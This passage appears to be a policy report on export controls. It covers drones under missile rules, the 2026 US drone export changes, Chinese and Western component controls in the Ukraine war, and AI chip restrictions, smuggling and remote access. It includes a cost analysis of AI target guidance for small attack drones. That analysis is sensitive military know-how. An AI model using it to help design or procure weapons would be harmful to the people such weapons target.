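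Membership does not guarantee restraint either. Russia belongs to the regime, yet since late 2023 it has fired North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine.

### Large armed drones

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime included uncrewed aircraft because a cruise missile is one. By the 2000s, the regime's range and payload thresholds also covered large drones that fly slowly, return to base and fire small missiles. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, which puts it in Category I alongside ballistic missiles.

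The United States refused to sell such drones to the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and China supplied them instead, according to Defense Daily. One of China's export models, the Wing Loong II, has an advertised weapons load of 480 kg, just under the regime's limit. China also agreed to set up a plant in Saudi Arabia to make as many as 300 drones. C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* cites a warning from RAND, an American research institute, that joint production could spread large drones further if the new factories also exported them.

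Other sellers exported armed drones with payloads well below the limit. Turkey, a member of the regime, exports the Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kg. An article from Carnegie Mellon University describes how Azerbaijan used TB2s and other imported weapons in 2020 to overcome much of Armenia's advantage in armour and artillery. Ukraine used TB2s against Russian forces in 2022. A drone needs far less than 500 kg of weapons to destroy a tank, so a threshold designed around nuclear warheads restricted American sales of Reapers without preventing the spread of armed drones.

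American companies complained that they were losing business. Defense Daily's *Congress Should Label UAVs As Combat Aircraft To Loosen Export Controls* describes a proposal from the Mitchell Institute, an air power research group, to take these drones out of the missile category altogether. The American government moved in that direction in three steps:

- In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II. It had failed to persuade the other members to adopt a speed limit, so it reinterpreted the guidelines on its own.
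- In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more case-by-case approval of Category I exports to close partners.
- In September 2025 the State Department began to review sales of military drones under the rules for fighter aircraft instead of those for missiles, a change described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls eased on military drones*.

The speed test separates a Reaper from most cruise missiles but works badly for newer weapons. Iran's Shahed-136 flies at less than 200 km/h, yet Russia uses it much like a cruise missile, to hit Ukrainian cities from hundreds of kilometres away.

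### The American drone rules of 2026

The Commerce Department regulates exports of commercial drones and loosened its rules twice in 2026. The old rules covered drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight. A company needed a licence to sell one to any country except Australia, Canada and Britain if the drone could stay up for an hour, or if it could stay up for 30 minutes and remain stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots).

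The first change, published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 20 January. It let companies sell drones in the 30-to-60-minute group without a licence to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms. It also let them sell some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners without individual licences, if the drones could not carry 500 kg for 300 km and the seller met reporting requirements. Officials expected these changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

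The second change went much further. On 13 August the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours and dropped the wind-gust test. The threshold had been 30 minutes for drones that passed the test and one hour for those that failed it.

Drones that can fly 300 km still need a licence for export to most countries under the missile rules, whatever they carry. Drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment also still need one, because officials feared that an adversary would buy a cheap drone and remove the sensor, according to the law firm Steptoe. Sales to military users in China, Venezuela and several other countries need a licence too. The August change tightened some controls, because some small drones that were previously unlisted now fall under these military-user rules, according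 to WSGR, another law firm.

The official reason for the change was foreign availability, which also weakens the Australia Group's controls. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) summarises the bureau's argument that universities openly teach, and open-source communities share, the knowledge needed to build drones that fly for more than an hour. On this argument, American licences burdened American companies without keeping drones from anyone else. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) adds that the old rules might have pushed foreign partners towards other suppliers.

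This argument is convincing for a drone that a buyer can order from several countries. It also suited the government's industrial policy. On the same day, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and parts, citing American manufacturers' heavy dependence on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries, many of them Chinese.

China has since adopted a similar threshold. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) reports that rules in force since 18 November require permission to export certain long-endurance drones, engines and autopilots. Chinese officials described part of the change as a response to technology that had become common in civilian use.

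### One drone under three sets of rules

An American quadcopter for surveying land might fly for 45 minutes, stay stable in gusts of 50 km/h, carry an ordinary camera and have a range of 30 km. Whether its maker needs a licence to export it depends on the buyer and the date.

| Buyer | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey company in Canada | No | No | No |
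| Survey company in Germany | Yes | No | No |
| Survey company in Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenyan army | Yes | Yes | No |
| Survey company in China | Yes | Yes | No, but the seller must check for military use |
| Chinese army | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any buyer in Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Kenyan army can now buy the quadcopter without a licence because the military-user rules apply only to certain countries.

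Small changes to the aircraft would change these results. If it could handle gusts of only up to 40 km/h, the German company could have bought it without a national security licence even before January. If it could fly for 75 minutes, the company could not have done so until August. If it carried a controlled thermal camera, it would still need a licence for Germany today.

Speed can also affect whether a drone is controlled. A drone that cruises at 110 km/h for two hours and 50 minutes covers about 312 km, so the missile rules cover it even though it stays below the three-hour limit. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs only 24 minutes to travel 40 km, the upper end of the range of Russia's Molniya. An attack drone with a battery just big enough for that trip would have fallen below even the old half-hour threshold.

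### What endurance leaves out

Suppose the Kenyan buyer has two of these quadcopters. One follows a fixed route over a field and takes photographs. The buyer has loaded the other with a model that recognises vehicles and steers the drone towards them. Both can fly for 45 minutes, so the export rules treated them alike when they left the United States.

Even the export rules for drone software depend on how long the drone can fly. Fox's *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) lists the software categories that the bureau freed from national security controls in August, all of them for drones that fly for less than three hours. Lester notes in *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) that companies can now export much civilian drone software, including operating updates, to most countries without a licence. A company could therefore need a licence to export a navigation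 program written for a drone that flies for just over three hours, but not the same program written for one that flies for just under three.

The August rule includes one test based on a drone's purpose rather than its performance. If a company designs or modifies a drone for a military customer and adds even one feature that civilian versions would not have, it has to consider whether the drone belongs on a stricter list of military goods. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this test as the main question for such drones. A model trained to recognise tanks could well count as a military feature if the manufacturer installed it.

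This test is easier to apply to hardware than to software. A bomb release has few civilian uses, but camera drones already use automatic tracking to film cyclists and skiers, so a manufacturer could reasonably call tracking a civilian feature. The test also covers only what the manufacturer built and sold, not a targeting model that the buyer added later.

Limits on range and payload worked for missiles because both were closely related to the danger. A missile with half the range, for example, threatens fewer cities. Endurance limits do not necessarily reduce a drone's autonomy, because a drone with half the endurance can be just as capable of choosing its own target. They may still be worth having, since they restrict how far away a drone can attack and how long it can search, but they restrict remotely piloted and autonomous drones equally.

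### RAND's advice and the case for tighter rules

According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), RAND found in a February 2026 report that American export controls on AI and uncrewed aircraft had fallen behind the technology and that the United States no longer had a monopoly on it. Very strict rules could therefore weaken American manufacturers and send foreign partners to Chinese ones. RAND recommended that officials focus less on widely available hardware and more on specialised military training data, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security get more money and technical staff.

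Training data is more closely tied to the function that causes concern than a motor is. Labelled footage of camouflaged tanks has few civilian uses, so officials could probably recognise it more easily than a military motor. But data is as easy to copy as a model, and controls on a dataset cannot stop an army from filming its own battlefield. Ukraine has millions of frames because its drones collect them every day. Controls on data would be most useful against a buyer that has not yet fought a war of this kind.

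Others worry that looser rules will speed up the spread of drones. When the United States introduced its 800 km/h test in 2020, Senator Robert Menendez called the decision reckless and warned that deadly weapons would reach governments that abuse human rights. Other countries may also follow the American example. Russia, for instance, could decide on its own that a weapon it wants to sell no longer counts as a missile, as the United States did with the Reaper.

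Licensing also lets officials check who is buying a drone before it leaves the country. The August rule ends that check for most sales of drones below the three-hour limit, and WSGR notes that foreign customers will not need permission to resell them to most countries either. Resale to Russia still needs a licence, but officials now have fewer records for tracing a drone that ends up there.

A US refusal to sell small drones probably makes little difference to the total supply, because the buyer can easily find another seller. The case for restraint is stronger for large armed drones. They need trained crews, munitions and spare parts, often from the original seller, and other sellers' drones are not always as good. Jordan bought armed drones from China after the United States turned it down, then put them up for sale in 2019, a few years later. The refusal did not keep Jordan from getting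 armed drones, but it may have left Jordan with worse ones.

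## Components of battlefield drones in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both build their own drones from parts, so rules on selling whole drones have little effect on them. Western governments have tried to cut Russia off from electronics since 2022, and China has restricted drone parts that Russia and Ukraine both buy since 2023. Some drones on each side run AI onboard, so the war offers the most direct evidence on whether governments can control AI-enabled weapons by restricting their parts.

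### A list built from wreckage

Western export controls on Russia cover a huge range of goods, so the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a shared list of 50 product categories to help exporters and customs officers focus on the most important. According to the European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024), officials chose parts that had been found in Russian weapons in Ukraine, such as the Kh-101 cruise missile and the Orlan-10 drone, along with the equipment needed to make such parts. They revise the list as investigators find new parts.

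| Tier | Contents | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processors, memory, amplifiers and other chips | 4 |
| 2 | Radio and satellite navigation equipment, some capacitors | 5 |
| 3.A | Cameras, antennas, transistors and other electronics | 16 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optics and aircraft parts | 9 |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | 11 |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | 5 |

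The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) gives Tier 1 the highest priority because Russia cannot make these chips itself and few companies elsewhere do. The chips are therefore necessary and fairly scarce, but they are hard to distinguish by use. Each category is a customs code, and a single code covers processors for both missiles and washing machines.

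Several organisations have catalogued the parts in captured weapons. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian systems, most of them from American companies. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, examined almost 2,800 foreign components. Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes its own finds in an online database.

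An inventory of drone parts shows what Russian factories managed to buy, but not how much they bought or what they failed to get. Some of the parts may have been in Russian warehouses before the invasion. But the Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which came out in 2023, so Russia must have obtained them while export controls were in force. Other Russian drones use the Chinese Orange Pi board, which Western governments have much less power to withhold.

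### How far Russian imports fell

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers mostly rely on what other countries report selling to it. Using these reports, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, estimate that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms factories needed more of them. Direct sales from the countries that imposed controls almost stopped. China's share rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent.

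Earlier studies were more pessimistic. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, reported that Russian imports of controlled battlefield goods had nearly returned to their pre-invasion level, through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. KSE Institute counted more than $22 billion of imports in the first ten months of 2023 that it considered critical to Russia's arms industry. Companies from the countries that imposed the controls were responsible for almost half of these goods, which mostly reached Russia through intermediaries.

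The studies count different goods and use different data. Researchers looking at 2023 could still obtain fairly complete records of individual shipments into Russia. In an earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) warn that sellers' reports miss some of the trade, particularly from China and Hong Kong, and that the United Arab Emirates publishes no figures by product. The value of imports may therefore have fallen less than reported. But Russia also paid higher prices, so the quantity probably fell more than the value.

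The results vary a good deal by type of part. Before the war, Russia bought most of its Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. The figure jumped to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. Hong Kong later became the main source, but its sales barely replaced the Dutch ones, and Risinger and colleagues think some of the chips were Western products resold at a markup. Bearings and optics were easier to replace. Russia found new sellers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its imports of these parts probably fell little.

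India's sales show how quickly a new supply route can open and close. In 2023 Russia typically bought between $1 million and $10 million of Tier 3.A electronics a month from India. By August 2024 it was buying $137 million a month. A senior American official had reportedly written to Indian banks in July, hinting at penalties for those that handled such payments, and by September monthly purchases had fallen to $7 million.

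Banks may be a better point of control than the goods. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* draws on more than 295,000 trade records for Tier 1 goods over 20 months. No government can investigate that many sales, but there are far fewer banks, and most of them depend on access to dollars.

### What Russia paid

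By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for listed goods, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war, and the gap seems to have narrowed recently. In 2021 Russia was already paying China more than other customers did, perhaps because it bought better goods or smaller quantities. The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers handle extreme prices and combine very different products.

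Economists at the Bank of Finland used a different method and also found large price increases. They estimate that the median price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for sanctioned goods from other countries (Fortune, 2025). According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia's spending on Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 per cent over the same period while the volume fell by 13 per cent, which means the average price doubled. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), the paper behind these figures, concludes that sanctions did limit Russia's access to the goods.

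A buyer can pay higher prices and still get as much. CEPII's *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), a policy brief from a French economics institute, finds that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced Western supplies to Russia of about two-thirds of strategic products. It attributes the higher prices mainly to sellers' larger profits rather than to the cost of roundabout routes. For those products, Western controls acted much like a tax that Russia paid to foreign sellers. How much this matters depends on the part's share of the weapon's cost and on how badly the buyer wants it.

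### China's share of drone parts

China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for small multirotor drones and their components, according to the RUSI paper *Drones* (Tollast, 2025). The Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* draws on official Ukrainian customs records and a survey of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers. It reports that China accounted for 88.9 per cent of the value of Ukraine's imported drone parts in the first five months of 2024.

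Figures for individual parts are less reliable. Several appear in *Tougher than the NDAA*, an LB.ua opinion article by a technology investor who gives no sources for them.

| Part | Estimate of China's share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | More than 80 per cent of world output (Snake Island Institute); 92 per cent (LB.ua) | Good on dominance, uncertain on the exact share |
| Motors | Virtually all drone motors until recently (Snake Island Institute) | No precise figure |
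| Batteries | Nearly half of lithium-ion cells, from three companies (LB.ua) | Unsourced; South Korea and Japan also have large producers |
| Flight controllers | More than 75 per cent (LB.ua) | Unsourced |
| Thermal cameras | About 90 per cent of those sold in Ukraine (Snake Island Institute) | A rough estimate |

Drone motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, which give a small motor enough turning force to lift a drone. Cheaper ferrite magnets are too weak. China made about 300,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets in 2024, while Europe expected to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025.

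Even so, drones need only a tiny share of China's magnet output. If each motor contains 10 grams of magnet, the 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine hoped to procure in 2025, with four motors each, would need 180 tonnes. That is 0.06 per cent of Chinese production and 9 per cent of Europe's. To keep magnets from Ukraine, China would have to monitor individual buyers and prevent resale, because trimming its total exports could still leave enough for drones. Europe could in principle meet all of Ukraine's demand. However, Tollast reports that carmakers will get the first of the new European magnets and that a drone maker might pay ten times the Chinese price for a non-Chinese magnet.

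### China's controls from 2023 to 2026

The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, before its government had imposed any wartime controls on drones. Official restrictions followed in stages, most of which the Snake Island Institute lists:

- In June 2023 China banned exports of long-range drones weighing more than 7 kg to both countries.
- In September 2023 it began to require licences for certain drone engines, thermal imagers, radio equipment and lasers.
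- In September 2024 it restricted flight control systems, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.
- In April 2025 it required licences for several rare earth elements and for some of the magnets that contain them.
- In October 2025 it announced further controls on strategic materials and rare earth processing technology. It soon undertook to suspend key rare earth restrictions, Taipei Times (2025) reported.

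The latest rules, which took effect in November 2026, cover long-endurance drones, engines and autopilots. In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues say the war pushed China to control some drone technology. They see the rare earth measures mainly as a response to American export controls and a source of leverage in that dispute.

The restrictions quickly affected Ukrainian manufacturers. By early 2024 flight controllers were very hard to get from China, and the price of some components had tripled. Twelve of the 30 manufacturers in the survey reported delayed deliveries from China. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the drone company Vyriy, said that buying through another country usually added only 1 or 2 per cent to the price but took longer.

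Russia had an easier time buying from China. In the first half of 2024 China sent it $14.5 million worth of complete drones directly, 72 times as much as it sent Ukraine, according to Tollast. Russian buyers could also outbid Ukrainian ones. The founder of another Ukrainian company, TAF Drones, was negotiating to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the factory.

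Despite the controls, Ukrainian production grew from between 3,000 and 5,000 drones in 2022 to more than 2.2 million in 2024, according to RUSI. The controls may still have slowed this growth, since money and demand were also increasing and output might otherwise have risen even faster.

### How quickly substitutes appeared

Ukraine replaced the simplest parts first. More than 85 per cent of the surveyed manufacturers now make their frames or buy them from other Ukrainian companies. Several firms were assembling flight controllers by 2024, and at least four now make thermal cameras, some for the same price as Chinese ones. Battery makers switched to South Korean and Taiwanese cells.

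Motors took longer to develop. The Ukrainian start-up Motor-G spent a year and a half developing its own and began mass production in December 2024. Within about a year it was making nearly 100,000 motors a month. Ukraine's target of 400,000 drones a month would require 1.6 million motors a month.

Most of these products still contain Chinese parts. Ukrainian thermal cameras often use Chinese lenses and sensors, and Motor-G's motors contain Chinese magnets. Vyriy tried to build a drone entirely from local parts and succeeded except for the magnets and some of the electronics. Small electronic parts are also hard to replace because the Chinese versions are so cheap. A Chinese power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents in bulk, while a Western equivalent may cost $1 to $1.50.

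China's recorded share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, with sellers in the EU supplying most of the rest. But 29 of 30 manufacturers said that China was still one of their main sources. Some of the parts from EU sellers are probably Chinese goods resold by middlemen in countries such as Poland.

The customs records also seem to miss many purchases. They show $135 million of imported parts in 2024, or about $60 for each of the 2.2 million drones Ukraine built that year. The foreign parts in a small attack drone usually cost much more than that, even when the frame is made in Ukraine.

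The United States is trying to create alternatives to Chinese components by guaranteeing demand. A Pentagon programme plans to spend $1.1 billion on more than 200,000 small attack drones. Since August 2026 it has required suppliers to use motors assembled, and magnets made, outside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to LB.ua. Chinese raw material remains acceptable until 2027. The idea is that non-Chinese magnets are expensive partly because factories make so few of them, so larger orders should lower the price.

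### What guidance adds to the cost of a drone

The table below lists component prices for a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by video and that can guide itself at the end of its flight. The controller price comes from Tollast, the battery price is within the Snake Island Institute's range of $90 to $130, and the guidance module price is the midpoint of the $50 to $100 range that CSIS gives for The Fourth Law's product. The other prices are assumptions. The total excludes the explosive, labour and the pilot's equipment.

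| Part | Cost | Sources outside China | If it were unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and propellers | $40 | Ukraine | No aircraft |
| Four motors | $60 | Ukraine, with Chinese magnets | No aircraft |
| Flight and speed controllers | $70 | Ukraine and the United States, often at a higher price | No aircraft |
| Battery | $100 | Ukraine, with South Korean or Taiwanese cells | No aircraft |
| Camera | $25 | Ukraine and Japan | Neither the pilot nor the software can see |
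| Video transmitter, radio and antennas | $55 | Ukraine, with some imported parts | The pilot cannot steer, but the software can |
| Guidance module | $75 | Ukraine and the United States | A pilot can still fly the drone |
| Copy of the trained model | $0 | Anyone who has the file | A pilot can still fly the drone |

The drone costs $350 without guidance and $425 with it. The AI adds one physical part and about a fifth to the price.

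With the hit rates used earlier, 15 per cent for hand-flown drones and 75 per cent for guided ones, each hit costs about $2,300 without guidance and $570 with it. An army would therefore keep buying guidance modules even if they became much more expensive. If *C* is the cost of the drone without guidance, *h* its hit rate, and *g* the hit rate with guidance, the module pays for itself up to a price of

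*P* = *C* × (*g*/*h* − 1) = $350 × (75/15 − 1) = $1,400

That is nearly 19 times the price in the table. If guidance only doubled the hit rate, the module would still be worth buying at up to $350. A fourfold increase in the module's price, like the one Russia faces on Chinese goods, would bring it to $300. Controls that only raise prices are unlikely to persuade either army to give up guidance.

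An outright shortage of guidance modules would be more effective, because the module is the only part in the table whose absence would remove the guidance but leave the drone usable. But the module is also one of the easiest parts to replace. A manufacturer can use a board from Nvidia, Raspberry Pi or Orange Pi, or a flight controller with built-in AI, such as Auterion's Skynode, which is made in Texas and Kyiv. Western governments cannot stop China from selling Orange Pi boards to Russia, and China cannot stop American companies from supplying Ukraine. Magnets are the hardest part to replace, but a shortage of them would ground both hand-flown and guided drones.

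Shortages of some parts might even encourage autonomy. Most small attack drones have a chip called the AT7456E, which displays speed, battery level and other readings on the pilot's video. Only China makes it, and the alternatives are expensive and awkward to fit. A drone that finds its own target can do without the chip because it has no pilot to read the display.

### Whether the controls on Russia worked

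The simplest argument that Western controls failed is that Russia keeps firing weapons that contain Western chips. It also obtained an American minicomputer released after the controls began. Russia now imports more computer-controlled machine tools and related components than before the war, mostly from China and at high prices. These imports should help it make more of its own parts.

But the wreckage that critics cite cannot show how many more weapons Russia would have built without export controls. Russia's reported imports of critical parts fell by more than half while its factories were expanding, and it paid more for the parts it got. KSE Institute found in 2024 that Russia had no substitute for many Western products, particularly advanced electronics, so each one it could not smuggle in probably hurt its weapons production. Overall, the controls seem to have left Russia with fewer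 weapons than it would otherwise have had. There is little evidence that they also made the weapons worse. Switching from an Nvidia module to an Orange Pi may reduce performance, but it also shows that an adequate board is available.

The controls seem to have done little to limit AI guidance in particular, because it requires little hardware. At $150 each, boards for 10,000 drones would cost $1.5 million, less than a tenth of what Russia spent on Dutch chips in a typical month of 2021. Imports could fall by far more than half and still cover these boards. Tollast found in late 2025 that only a small share of drones in the war used automated targeting, which he attributes to the difficulty of training computer vision rather than a lack of processors.

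## AI chips, export denial and the monitoring of training

The processors in drones are too cheap and common to withhold, but the chips in data centres are less common and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Companies use them to train large AI models and to run those models for millions of people. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones from China. Some researchers also want rival states to monitor each other's chips, much as inspectors monitor uranium.

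### Why chips look like fissile material

Only a few companies can make leading AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it.

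Chips designed by American firms provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia's alone provided 67 per cent, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The United States, Europe and Japan supply 89 per cent of chipmaking equipment by value. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) argues that this concentration makes computing power much easier for governments to control than algorithms or know-how. No export rule could have kept the ideas behind OpenAI's o1 in America, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that roughly matched o1 a little more than four months after it came out.

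Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100-generation chips, introduced in 2022, each use about 1.4 kilowatts including server and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Daley adds that a big training run produces evidence before the model is finished, which gives other states a chance to react.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The rules have changed often, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit them.

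- In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sold to China. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links.
- In October 2023 officials dropped the link test, which brought the H800 under control. They also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, a change covered in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed.
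- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule". It extended chip licensing to the whole world and also covered the weights of some closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
- In January 2026 the government stopped refusing nearly all sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge them case by case.
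- In November 2026 it restricted remote use of chips by Chinese companies and formally withdrew the diffusion rule.

The H20 shows how a limit on processor speed can still leave a chip useful for running AI models. Its processor was slow, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which suits running a trained model. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States allowed sales again that July, but China then restricted imports.

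### A chip on each side of the line

The current rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP* = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 36,000.

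The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800. The B200 exceeds both, with a bandwidth of 8,000, so officials will normally refuse to license it for China. AMD's MI325X, also named in the rule, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

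A seller of H200s must meet other conditions too. Its shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The sale must also comply with existing rules on military users. These checks on the buyer are sensible, but they do not let officials see what the chips compute after they arrive.

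The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. Actual sales have been far smaller. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. China's earlier restrictions on the H20 suggest that American licences are not the only limit on this trade.

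### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time in, for example, a Malaysian data centre and sending its training data over the internet. This was generally legal until November 2026, as long as the data centre's owner was not Chinese. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for controlled chips wherever the companies were located, but it covered sales of the chips rather than rental.

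The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think chips are likely to be diverted. Most buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement.

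Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a large amount at a combined TPP of 12 million, whether at one data centre or across several that work as one. That is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule seems to have had some effect already. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. But the paper points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering several further bills. One, which the House of Representatives has passed, would give officials clearer authority over remote access, and another would require better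 tracking of chips.

### How many chips China has

Analysts usually compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing speed. Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.7 and 2.8 million. The first adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access. The second works backwards from how much computing Chinese companies seem to do. The agreement is encouraging, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?* acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

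Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The figure excludes smuggled chips.

China's own production has not filled the gap. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. One reason is that, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year*, no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei ships its own without naming the supplier.

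Export policy could substantially change the US lead over China in AI computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. With unrestricted sales of H200 chips, it would have 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

### How many were smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

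The estimate combines two methods. One starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to lawful buyers, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each one probably sells. They give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Another analyst's earlier estimate for roughly the same period was 452,000.

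The evidence behind the first method is weaker than it appears, because two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents listed. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, and an audit by Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the listed cases would total about 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

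The Megaspeed audit casts doubt on chip accounting, even if every chip was where it should have been. Auditors temporarily lost track of more than a third of one customer's stock, although chips, unlike plutonium powder, have serial numbers.

Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find a much larger mismatch for Taiwan, but servers that pass through a third country explain some of the gap, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it ships the server. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far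 more than ordinary servers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records as well as trade data and found that universities were among the likely buyers of restricted chips.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Export denial is widely evaded, but it still has some effect. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If so, China's legal and smuggled chips together would make up only about 8 per cent of that stock.

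### What Chinese developers have achieved

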